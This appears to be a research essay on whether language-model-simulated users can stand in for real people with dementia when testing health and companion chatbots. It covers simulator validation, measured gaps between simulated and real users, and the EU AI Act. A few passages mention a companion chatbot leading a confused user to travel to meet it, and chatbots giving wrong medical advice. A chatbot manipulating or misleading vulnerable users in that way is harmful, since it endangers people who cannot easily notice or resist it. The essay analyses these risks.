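Later evidence also exposed faults in the simulator. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain that in 2008 they lacked reliable data on how the parameters vary together in people with type 1 diabetes, so they used the variation from adults without diabetes and changed some of the averages. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, which is the danger a safety test most needs to capture.

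In the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues changed how insulin acts when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. They tested the change to insulin action with data from 32 patients, fitting the model to each patient's readings until glucose fell to 60 milligrams per decilitre and then predicting the rest. As the researchers expected, the predictions were too low, because the version they tested left out the body's own defences against low blood sugar. The test supports the direction of the change, but the gap between predicted and measured glucose could also hide other errors.

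Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both the earlier and the improved versions only for simulating a single meal. A person's response to insulin changes during the day, but the simulated patients' parameters stayed fixed, so results for several meals would not have been realistic.

### Adding behaviour to the diabetes simulator

Diabetes also depends on behaviour, since people misjudge their meals, take insulin late and ignore alarms. Roversi, Camerlingo and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes management*, added a model of these decisions to a later version of the simulator and ran a much broader sensitivity analysis than Zhu and colleagues did. They simulated 100 adults for two weeks at a time and tried about 3,500 changes to ten kinds of behaviour. They also included a fake factor, such as the number of phone calls a person makes each day,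 to check that the method would not show a false effect.

For each factor, they estimated how much the time spent with low blood sugar would change if the factor moved across its whole plausible range. Consistently misjudging the carbohydrate in meals had the largest effect, 2.05 percentage points, while taking insulin later relative to the meal had an effect of 1.09 points. Someone testing a medication assistant could rank forgetting, misreading and distrust in the same way, then collect real data on whichever mattered most. The method assumes that effects are linear near typical behaviour and can be added together, so it could miss a danger that arises only when someone both forgets a tablet and distrusts the reminder.

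This kind of behaviour is still easier to model than a conversation with a confused person. Roversi and colleagues could base the size of simulated meals on clinical data and calculate how a mistake about a meal affects the body using equations that other researchers had already tested. There are no comparable equations for how a chatbot's false statement leads a person to believe it, or how that belief leads them to act, for example by walking to the station.

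Dementia is also harder to measure than blood glucose. A glucose sensor takes readings throughout the day, in the same unit for everyone, so a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious. No sensor records whether a woman with dementia believes she has taken her tablet. Researchers can ask her, but the question may remind her of the tablet and change her answer.

The artificial pancreas also interacts with its user in a simple way, by receiving a glucose reading and delivering a dose. A chatbot can receive and produce almost any sentence, so a test of how users respond to one wording may not apply to another. The diabetes simulator replaced animal experiments, which are an imperfect guide to people. A medication chatbot can't be tested on animals, so a simulated user would have to replace a small, supervised trial with real users, which is a higher standard to meet.

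The easiest part of the precedent to copy would be the narrow scope of the FDA's acceptance. Researchers could try to validate a simulated user for one situation, such as hearing a recorded prompt at a washbasin. The COACH trial filmed six people in 40 handwashing sessions each, which is the right kind of evidence because it shows how often the same person follows, ignores or objects to a prompt. A team could build simulated users from some of the sessions and test whether they predict what happened in the rest. Six people are far too few to represent everyone with dementia, and accurate predictions about handwashing would be little evidence that the simulated users respond realistically to a chatbot that gives advice on tablets.

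## Where simulated people differ from real ones

Nobody has yet compared simulated handwashers with the COACH recordings, but researchers have compared simulated and real users of chatbots that give medical advice. The real users were ordinary adults, so the results are only indirect evidence about people with cognitive impairment.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had doctors write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and gave them to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used their usual sources, mostly search engines or health websites. The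 researchers then repeated the chatbot part with GPT-4o playing the participant in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Chose the right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using the chatbots | less than 44.2% | less than 34.5% |
| Simulated users using the chatbots | 57.3% | 60.7% |

Real people with a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than people without one, and they were worse at naming conditions. The simulated results alone would have given a developer little reason to expect this. Simulated users scored almost the same as the chatbots alone on choosing a course of action, so that part of the simulation tested little beyond the chatbots themselves.

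Bean and colleagues read 30 of the real users' conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots still brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the human conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their answers. The simulated user had the entire scenario in its prompt. It was told to write short messages in everyday language and not to invent symptoms, but nothing in its instructions would make it overlook a symptom or ignore a good suggestion.

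The simulated users also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If each had a 43% chance of being right, the average for real participants, this would happen in about 0.4% of combinations. Bean and colleagues report the simulated users' accuracy as 57.3%, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points that treats the 300 conversations as independent. But ten runs that nearly always agree provide little more information than one, so the margin is closer to 18 points when the result is applied to other medical problems.

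The simulation gave little indication of which scenarios people find hardest, though even an overly optimistic simulation could have done so. When simulated users of GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 10 points higher, and the relationship was no stronger for the other two chatbots. It was weak partly because the simulated scores jumped between 0% and 100%, while human scores presumably stayed between those extremes. That does not explain the results for naming conditions, where the simulated scores had no relationship with the human ones.

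The study has clear limits. The models date from 2024, a single short prompt produced every simulated user, and the human participants were imagining an illness rather than experiencing one. Better simulators might match real people more closely.

### Newer simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same customer-service assistant and the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. More capable language models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

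Zhou and colleagues also tried four models trained specifically to imitate people. These models made the assistant look worse than it did with real users, probably because they had trouble following the task instructions. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of one simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The prompt was tested on only 50 tasks, so a better one may still exist.

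Even a simulation that gets the average right can be wrong about individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that an assistant's success rate with simulated users would average 50%. With real speakers of Standard American English, the rate was 50.6%. But on the tasks where the assistant always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants, and on those where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance may have made the hardest tasks look harder than they were, since the researchers picked them because the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs. Unlucky runs cannot explain the gap on the easier tasks, where the assistant did better with simulated users than with real people.

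*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. This is plausible for a task like maths tutoring, where a profile can list what the student knows. A profile of someone with dementia would also have to specify what the person has forgotten and when they might remember it.

### Errors that hide harm and errors that exaggerate it

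A simulated population can be wrong in several ways at once, and the same error can hide one harm while exaggerating another.

| Error | Harm looks smaller when | Harm looks larger when |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variation | The most vulnerable users are missing | The typical user is too impaired |
| Too much competence and fluency | Users explain themselves well and notice mistakes | Users carry out bad advice that real people would ignore |
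| Portrayal from the outside | A cheerful stereotype hides distress and refusal | Helplessness replaces skills and routines |
| Data only from people who can consent | Severe impairment is missing | The volunteers have unusually complex needs |
| Reports from carers | Carers overlook pain or fear | Carers' own exhaustion lowers their ratings |
| Few languages and cultures | The assistant understands simulated users better than real ones | The simulation treats an unfamiliar way of speaking as a deficit |
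| Fixed severity | Bad days and later decline are missing | The user's worst day repeats every day |
| No carers | A carer would have added a mistake | A carer would have caught the mistake |

### Too little variation

*The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression are more alike than real ones. The study told 17 language models that they were mildly, moderately, moderately severely or severely depressed and had them fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). It then compared each model with real people who had the same total score. Among those with high totals, at least 99% of the simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of the real people. Some real people slept badly but could concentrate, for example. Across several questionnaires, real people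 with the same total varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did.

There is a mathematical limit on how much they can vary:

H(answers) ≤ I(description; answers) + Σ H(answer k | description)

The variety in a simulated patient's answers, measured as entropy in bits, is the information that the patient's description carries into the answers plus the total randomness that remains in each answer. A description that names only one of four severities contains at most two bits. If the model nearly always gives the same answers to the same description, a thousand runs will produce little more than four different patients. A prompt that says only that the user has moderate Alzheimer's disease limits variety in the same way.

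Simulated patients varied less than real ones, and adding enough independent random noise to make them as varied almost erased the pattern of which symptoms occur together. This matters because lapses that occur together are often the dangerous ones, as when a patient forgets to take her medication and misses the assistant's reminder on the same day.

Giving each model a real person's answers to act out worked better, restoring between half and two-thirds of the variation in simulated interviews. Doing this for dementia would require detailed records of individual people's lapses, but clinical data were too scarce even for the dialogues that Song and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues needed.

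### Too much competence and fluency

Real users write much less than simulated ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's messages were polite about three times as often. While a real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", a simulated one tends to give her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase in one message, so the assistant doesn't have to ask for them.

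There are two likely causes. The prompt contains all the facts, so the model does not have to remember or look for them, and its style drifts back towards that of a helpful assistant (persona drift). Changing the style does not remove the model's knowledge of the facts. *Think Like a Doctor* made simulated patients vaguer, but reviewers noticed that some still offered their own diagnosis, such as a link to an earlier blood clot.

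The usual checks for realism may miss this. When three doctors compared the vaguer patients in that study with the original ones, they agreed little more than chance would predict, although they agreed more often when they had a clear preference and knew the medical field. Automated judges can even give simulated users higher scores for being unrealistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, largely because the simulated users wrote more and followed up more often. A developer who picks the simulator with the highest score could therefore get the one least like a confused person.

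### Portrayals from the outside

When a prompt names a disability, the model may draw on what people without that disability write about it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, trace this to the training text, which seldom identifies its author. For example, a sentence that mentions blind people may well have been written by a sighted person.

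Researchers asked people from 16 groups to write about their lives and opinions, and asked outsiders and four language models to answer as members of those groups. When the question was what it is like to live in American society with impaired vision, in 18 of 24 comparisons the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. One model, asked about immigration, wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though a person with impaired vision may have views on immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight.

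That study used models from 2023, and its results may not apply to dementia. The closest condition it covered, attention deficit disorder, did not show the same consistent pattern. But the mechanism could well be stronger for dementia, because people with severe impairment rarely write about it, while their relatives and doctors often do. A model may therefore reproduce the repeated questions that alarm a daughter but miss how hard her mother finds it to be corrected all day.

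Other simulated people are too cheerful. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) had three models write social media posts as people with autism, blindness, depression and other conditions, and compared them with posts by disabled people on Reddit. The models often softened or left out the distress in the real posts. People who post about a disability may be looking for support, so the real posts may be gloomier than average. But a companion chatbot has to respond well to people in that state of mind, and testing it on overly cheerful simulated people would make it look safer than it is.

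Positive stereotypes can also make simulated people less resistant than real ones. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often describe those with Down syndrome as friendly, affectionate and cheerful. A simulated user with only those traits would never refuse help. The team's program for flagging stereotypes scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but most of its examples were GPT-4's variations on 30 sentences, so the score is little evidence that it would catch stereotypes nobody had thought of. The team also interviewed ten carers and professionals about the simulated people, but no one with Down syndrome.

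Wang and colleagues suggest describing people by their behaviour instead of a sensitive label when the aim is to cover a range of responses. In a dementia test, this could mean telling the model simulating Margaret that she keeps her tablets by the kettle and remembers her old address but not this morning, without naming a diagnosis. The tester would still need evidence that people like Margaret exist and of how common they are.

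### People missing from the data

The evidence used to build simulated people usually comes from people who were able and willing to join a study. About two million people in England and Wales have significantly impaired decision-making, according to *Feasibility, effectiveness and costs of a decision support intervention*, and research often leaves them out. *A systematic review and narrative synthesis of the research provisions* covered 28 studies of adults with conditions that can affect the capacity to consent, seven of which excluded anyone the researchers judged to lack that capacity. A Peruvian study, *The patient journey for people with dementia and their carers in Peru*, excluded people with moderate to severe impairment because their answers might be unreliable. That rule is defensible for an interview study, but a simulator built on such interviews would have no evidence about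 the people most likely to misunderstand an assistant.

Some studies also require participants to have a carer. *Insights into designing educational materials for persons living with dementia* reports on discussions about medication that excluded people with dementia who had no care partner. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, ten of the 11 participants had support from a care partner. People without a carer have nobody at home to notice an assistant's wrong answer, so leaving them out makes harm look smaller.

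People in most dementia cohorts are also better educated and better off than census data would predict, according to *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging*. Eligibility rules that seem purely medical can skew a sample by ethnicity. The survey in *Priorities of people living with Alzheimer's and care partners* at first excluded people who also had vascular dementia, and recruiters noticed that this kept out a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people. The researchers changed the rule and recruited a group closer to the US population.

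For severe dementia, the missing information often comes from carers, who tend to rate the person's quality of life lower than the person would. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, combined 96 studies and found a gap of 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own opinion and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the person would.

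Carers' answers may also make people with dementia look more alike than they are. *Health-related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 174 pairs of people with dementia and their carers. The carers chose the middle options about twice as often. They tended to report problems where the person reported none, and milder problems where the person reported some. The way the researchers grouped the answers exaggerates this pattern, since nobody can rate a person as better than "no problems". Even so, a simulated population based on carers' answers would probably have too few people at either extreme.

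The evidence is mixed on which parts of life carers judge best. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that carers and the people they care for agree more about visible things, such as mobility, than about feelings. Buchholz and colleagues found the best agreement on pain and discomfort and the worst on everyday activities. Participants in both papers scored about 19 on average on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which suggests that most had mild or moderate impairment. Carers' judgements are hardest to compare with people's own reports in severe dementia, where testers depend most on carers.

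### Few recordings, languages and cultures

Dementia researchers have relied heavily on one set of recordings, the Pitt Corpus. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* used transcripts from the corpus in which 168 people with Alzheimer's disease and 98 healthy people describe a drawing of a busy kitchen. The task brings out vague wording and trouble keeping track of what one is saying, but it doesn't involve asking for help, disagreeing or following advice. The people with Alzheimer's were also older on average (71 versus 65) and had less education (12 years versus 14), so a model that learns to sound like them may partly learn to sound older and less educated.

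Language models can learn patterns in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate models on the speech of people with and without the disease, then had them generate new text. On most of 41 language features, the average for the generated text was similar to that of the matching group of people. This is better evidence of realism than a convincing transcript, but similar averages don't show whether simulated speakers differ from each other as much as real ones do. The text also came from the three pairs of models that were best at telling the groups apart, which favours clear differences between the groups.

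Other recordings have similar gaps. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, which covers speech-based detection of cognitive decline, counted 2,800 participants, of whom only 178 had mild cognitive impairment. Ten of the studies were in English, three were multilingual, and only five reported education. Until recently, the US network of Alzheimer's research centres collected most of its data in American English. *Cognitive data harmonization in the ADRC Network and beyond* notes that some bilingual patients lose both languages at a similar rate, while others lose more of the weaker one. A simulator based on people who speak only English cannot represent either pattern. Bilingual users are not rare, since five of the 11 participants in the study of on-screen prompts had a first language other than English.

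Seshadri and colleagues show how a simulation can hide a failure that affects one group. Their assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 percentage points for AAVE speakers, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

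Researchers are building larger collections of recordings. SpeechDx, for example, is recording about 2,000 people repeatedly over time, according to *Multi-modal data analysis for early detection of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. Repeated recordings could help separate lasting differences between people from a single person's good and bad days.

### Changing abilities and the people nearby

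Most simulated users have the same severity of impairment throughout a test. Real people's abilities can change between morning and evening, and *Complex and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials* calls for trials to plan for participants whose capacity to consent fluctuates. An assistant tuned to someone's average ability may be too permissive when they are more impaired than usual and too restrictive when they are less impaired.

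A real person's impairment can worsen over years, so a test that simulates only their condition at the start can underestimate later harm. Suppose a man misses 10% of an assistant's mistakes when he starts using it and 50% two years later (invented figures). If the decline is steady, he misses 30% on average, three times as many as the test would predict. The increase in harm could be smaller if he also uses the assistant less, as carers in Meng and colleagues' interviews said severely impaired people did. His wishes may also change, so scoring the same restriction against a fixed set of values could give the wrong result at either time.

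Many simulations also leave out relatives, who may ask the questions, press the buttons or check the answers. In Buchholz and colleagues' study, everyone had a carer, but about a third of the people with dementia lived alone. If a carer in the same home caught 60% of the mistakes that the person missed, and a carer living elsewhere caught none, about 60 of every 100 missed mistakes in such a group would get past both the person and the carer. A simulation without carers would give a figure of 100, and one in which everybody had a live-in carer would give 40.

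Carers can see a danger and still be unable to prevent harm, as happened with Thongbue Wongbandue's family. They can also make mistakes, such as typing the name of the wrong tablet. Simulated carers therefore need to make mistakes and sometimes fail to prevent harm.

### Exaggerated impairment

Most of the comparisons above make an assistant look safer or more successful than it is. The opposite error is also well documented, at least for depression. *The Average Patient* reports that models prompted to be mildly depressed typically scored 12 on the PHQ-9, in the moderate range. Those prompted to be moderately or moderately severely depressed also typically scored one range too high. Two models still scored too high at least 94% of the time when their prompts mentioned only a mild effect on daily life, so the word "depressed", which may suggest a diagnosis, does not seem to be the only cause.

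Differences between simulated and real people can make a good product look bad. One program interviewed simulated patients and estimated how severe their condition was. It put only 20% to 26% of them in the severity range given in their prompts, but it placed 42% to 61% correctly when the simulated patients acted out real people's answers. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the simulated patients.

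Untrained people may be better than language models at imitating injured people. The same paper used data from a study in which students pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. The pretenders answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total score, while the models did so at most 37% as often. There were only 39 pretenders, but the gap is large. They seem to have understood that an injured person does not have every symptom on the list.

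Designing simulated patients for training can encourage exaggeration. The 30 mental-health professionals and trainees who tried *SimAI* (2026) and other simulators rated them partly on their usefulness for training. Some valued difficult behaviour, and one praised a simulated patient who asked to leave "before I lose control". A simulated nursing home of such patients would probably have far more crises than a real one.

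A similar problem arose earlier in disability research. Wang and colleagues mention experiments in which blindfolded sighted people stood in for blind people but did not behave like them. One difference is practice, since someone who has just put on a blindfold has not had years to learn a route. Similarly, a person simulated by telling a language model to forget things has no notes on the fridge and no lifelong habit of taking tablets with breakfast. Simulating the loss of an ability without the routines people develop to cope with it makes the simulated user too helpless.

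Suppose a developer decides to let people with mild impairment change their own reminders only if simulated users do so correctly at least 95% of the time. Real users would manage 97%, but simulated users with exaggerated impairment manage 85%, so the developer requires a relative's approval for every change. Many of Meng and colleagues' participants resented this kind of restriction. The mistake is also hard to discover after release, because the assistant never lets people try and so its records contain no evidence that they would have succeeded. If the simulation had understated impairment instead, somebody might eventually have reported an accident.

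## Whether simulation can replace trials and the participation of impaired people

A small study with real people would probably have prevented that developer's mistake. If 60 people with mild impairment had each changed one reminder under supervision, about 58 would have succeeded, compared with the 51 the simulation predicted.

The modest argument for simulated users is that developers should simulate first, because an untested assistant could harm people who cannot readily consent to try it, and simulation can reveal some of those harms without putting anyone at risk. The strong argument adds that if the simulation reveals no serious harm, the developer can release the assistant without a trial. A company that tests a chatbot only on simulated users before release is acting on the strong argument, even if it would not say so.

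### The case for simulating first

The danger depends on what the assistant does. Wrong advice about insulin could kill someone, while a music player that plays old songs will probably do no worse than annoy its user. Volunteers could try the music player straight away, so the modest argument for testing on simulated people first applies mainly to assistants that could injure or badly frighten people.

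Most people with severe dementia cannot consent to research, but many people with milder impairment can if researchers take the time to explain. Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate impairment for 35 to 55 minutes each. They used simple language, asked about one thing at a time, and repeated questions to check that both sides had understood. If someone's capacity was limited, they also asked the carer for consent. Doctors had first screened people for their ability to communicate, so the study provides little evidence about those who cannot hold a conversation. Being interviewed is also less risky than trying a prototype that gives advice about medication.

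Help from a relative can make consent harder as well as easier. In a discussion paper by people with dementia and carers, Salomon, Vella and colleagues (2026) quote someone who says, "I feel I can make my own decisions". The person also admits to not always seeing the full picture, and finds it difficult to decide when a worried husband suggests what to do. A researcher who asks the couple together may get the husband's answer instead of the person's own.

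There is good evidence that simulation reveals some harms from chatbots in general, since simulated patients with limited health literacy exposed errors that textbook questions would have missed. Nobody has yet measured how many harms it reveals for people with dementia, but the modest argument depends only on it revealing some of them.

A more serious objection is that if a developer first spends a year refining an assistant on simulated users, people with dementia may not see it until the design is expensive to change. This is a good reason to involve them earlier, but not to give them an untested prototype. Before a prototype exists, they can help decide what the assistant should do and which outcomes should count as harm in the simulation.

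### What advocates of participation ask for

Researchers distinguish involvement, which means helping to plan and review research, from taking part as a subject. Much of what advocates demand is involvement, which need not expose anyone to a prototype. Alzheimer Europe (2023), a federation of national dementia associations, cited the principle "nothing about us without us" when it invited people to advise on European research, including AI for dementia. *Alzheimer Europe's position on involving people with dementia in research through PPI* (2017), which people with dementia helped to draft, also concerns patient and public involvement (PPI).

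They were members of the European Working Group of People with Dementia. Everyone in the group has dementia, and the members elect their own chair, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Working Group of People with Dementia begins new mandate* (2026). Alzheimer Europe reports in a newsletter that the group has given feedback on an AI chatbot from a research project called eBRAIN-Health. This is direct evidence that some people with dementia can comment usefully on such products. But national associations nominate the members, who are probably more articulate and better supported than most people with dementia, so their comments cannot replace those of people with severe impairment.

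People with dementia can also point out what developers leave out of their simulations. Salomon and colleagues quote a warning that AI-assisted cold calls from familiar-looking numbers can be dangerous, "particularly if you are having a bad day", but most simulated users don't have bad days. When Alzheimer Europe (2026) launched the discussion paper, it noted that the obstacles people face come from the way society is organised as well as from their impairments. A simulation that models only a user's lapses can easily make a badly worded prompt look like a failure of memory.

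Schicktanz and colleagues would use their nursing-home simulation to complement stakeholder participation, not replace it. They would show stakeholders the simulated consequences before asking how much support a device should give. They argue that few people could say in the abstract how many times a watch should give directions before calling a carer. They add that interview studies tend to be small and that people judge future devices by the ones they already know.

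This is a sensible use of simulation. Its main purpose is to find out what people mean by values such as safety, so it does not require accurate predictions. But the stakeholders given as examples are ethicists, engineers, healthcare providers and patient advocates. For people with dementia to take part, someone has to present the results in a form they can follow, such as two short animations of the same resident getting lost and finding the way again.

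### Whether a clean simulation is enough

The strong argument, that simulation can replace trials, requires much more of a simulation. In a study by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did well with medical chatbots that real people struggled to use, and the paper recommends testing with diverse real users before any public release in healthcare. Medical exam questions were no better as a substitute for real users. In several cases, people using a chatbot scored below 20%, although the chatbot itself scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions.

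Schicktanz and colleagues also reject the strong argument. They write that simulation cannot remove the need to assess a device in real use, partly because people's values and preferences change as dementia progresses. Their own model is too simple for choosing a watch's policy, but they are confident that adequate models are possible, and cite a simulation of Covid contact tracing in Austria. The comparison is optimistic, because epidemic modellers can check their predictions against recorded cases, and nobody keeps a similar count of how often people with dementia act on bad advice.

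A defender of the strong argument could reply that small trials are poor evidence too. The COACH trial had six participants. Even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of that harm would have been 39%, so the trial could not have ruled out a harm that affects one user in ten.

Trials can reveal behavior that nobody thought to program into a simulation, and a single surprise can be enough to change a design. In the COACH trial, residents' slow hand-drying triggered false prompts. This mattered even though six people were too few to show how common the problem would be. Thousands of clean simulation runs do not replace a trial, because they test only the behavior that was programmed.

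The argument that simulation can replace trials is more plausible for updates. Developers may change a chatbot every few weeks and cannot run a new trial each time. If people with cognitive impairment have already tested an assistant, and the simulation correctly predicted what they did, a new simulation that finds no problems could be enough for a minor change. It would not be enough if the update altered how people respond, for instance by giving the assistant a warmer voice that makes them more trusting.

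### What a real study is worth

A real study costs money, takes time and may distress the participants. Health economists use value-of-information analysis to work out when one is worthwhile. The central idea is that information has value only if it could change a decision. The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max over d of NB(d, θ)] − max over d of E[NB(d, θ)]

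Here d is the decision, θ is the unknown facts, and NB is the net benefit, usually the monetary value of health gains minus costs. E means the average over all possibilities, weighted by probability. The first term is the average result if the developer learns the facts and then decides. The second is the average result of the best decision the developer can make now.

Suppose that releasing an assistant will produce a net benefit of either +10 or −20, with equal probability, and that not releasing it will produce 0. (These figures are invented.) Releasing it now would produce an average of −5, so not releasing it is better. With perfect information, the developer would release it only in the good case, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 5 − 0 = 5, and no study that costs more than that is worth doing.

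A simulation gives imperfect information. Say it catches 60% of harmful assistants and never raises a false alarm. Half of all assistants are good and pass, and another 20% are harmful and pass anyway. If the developer releases whatever passes, the average result is

0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 1

The simulation is therefore worth 1. If it caught only half of the harmful assistants, the result would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 0. The simulation would then be worth nothing, because the developer would have no reason to release an assistant even if it passed.

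After a clean result from the better simulation, the chance that the assistant is harmful falls from 50% to 29% (0.2 / 0.7). Perfect information from a real study is then worth (0.2 / 0.7) × 20 ≈ 5.7, up from 5 before the simulation. The value rises because the developer is now ready to release the assistant, so a study could keep a harmful product from reaching people, whereas before the simulation the developer would have kept it off the market and a study could only have led to the release of a good one.

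On these figures, the strong argument would be right if simulation could bring the remaining chance of harm below 5%. Suppose a real study would settle the question and its total burden, including any distress to participants, is 1. Below 5%, the study would no longer be worthwhile, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. Starting from even odds, a simulation would have to catch about 95% of harmful assistants to bring the chance that low. Nobody knows what share current simulations would catch for users with dementia, and finding out requires comparisons with real users.

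A real study is also easier to justify for a chatbot with a million users than for a watch used in one nursing home. The benefits and harms of a release grow with the number of users, while the cost of a study stays roughly the same.

Analysts can also calculate the value of learning a single fact, such as how often users notice a wrong dose. If no plausible answer would change the decision, there is little reason to ask people with dementia to help measure it. However, the method gives no value to discovering a harm the analyst has not thought of, which is one of the best reasons for a trial. It also combines participants' distress and future users' benefits into one total, although many people would object to upsetting someone who cannot consent, however large the benefit to others.

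### Between simulation and a full trial

Several methods involve people but are cheaper or safer than a full trial. An actor can play the user, as one did in the early test of a handwashing model. Unlike a computer model, an actor can physically drop the soap or turn towards a voice, and no patient is at risk. But an actor's portrayal may be as much an outsider's view of impairment as a language model's.

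Another option is to give real users an imaginary problem. Bean and colleagues' participants sought advice about invented illnesses, so a wrong answer could not hurt them. Someone with mild impairment could ask a chatbot about a fictional neighbour's tablets. The person might later remember the advice but forget that the neighbour was fictional. Using a made-up medicine would reduce that risk.

In a supervised trial, the participant uses the assistant for its real purpose while a researcher or carer watches. A pill box can hold dummy pills, and the researcher can stop the trial at the first sign of distress, even if a relative has signed the consent form. Such a trial would reveal misunderstanding and fright that simulated users may lack. It would also miss some harm, because people may behave more carefully when someone is watching, and the supervisor may correct a mistake that would go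 unnoticed at home.

The Longitude Prize on Dementia, a competition for technologies that help people stay independent, shows how a funder can involve people with dementia throughout development. In *Trevor Salomon, Chair of the European Dementia Carers Working Group, reveals*, Salomon (2026) recalls serving on an advisory panel of six people with dementia and six carers. According to Alzheimer's Society's *Longitude Prize on Dementia*, 24 teams received £80,000 each to design and test an idea over 16 months. Five finalists then received £300,000 each to build a real-world prototype, and the organisers put them in touch with people with dementia to test the prototype's usability.

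*Innovation by Design* (De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the £1 million prize went to CrossSense, AI smart glasses that help people recognise objects and other people. This arrangement keeps spending low until a design has shown promise, and it involves people with dementia long before the product is on sale. However, usability tests mainly show whether people can use a product and want to. They are usually too small to measure rare harms, such as the glasses identifying a stranger as a trusted relative.

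A developer can also release an assistant to a few users first. In the example above, suppose 5% of users receive it and their experience shows whether it is harmful. A good assistant eventually goes to everyone, for a gain of 10, while a harmful one is stopped after a loss of 5% of 20, or 1. The average result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, close to the 5 expected with perfect information.

That result depends on the developer noticing the harm. People with severe impairment seldom complain, so the developer would have to look for other signs, such as tablets that run out early or more calls to carers. The first users are also, in effect, trial subjects, and they may have less protection than people in a trial if nobody has told them that the company is still looking for dangers.

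### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act deals with testing mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include many AI medical devices, because the class covers those that need an independent safety assessment under EU device law. General chatbots and companions will often fall outside this class. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so the relevant parts of the Act apply from different dates.

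| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability | 2 February 2025 |
| Conditions for testing high-risk systems on people in real settings | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to test high-risk systems in listed uses, such as biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to test high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

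The ban covers some chatbots that are not high-risk. As *Prohibited AI Practices* summarises it, a system may not exploit a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Intent is not required. The law firm Holla reads "vulnerabilities" as including cognitive ones. A companion chatbot that persuaded a confused user to travel to meet it might fall under the ban, although a court would have to decide whether that counts as exploitation.

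The European Commission's *Article 9* will require providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers have set in advance. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm vulnerable groups. Testing in real-world conditions is optional, so a provider could try to meet the article with simulated users alone. A threshold such as one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations would suit a simulation. But the article does not say how closely simulated users must resemble real ones, and the threshold means little without such a requirement.

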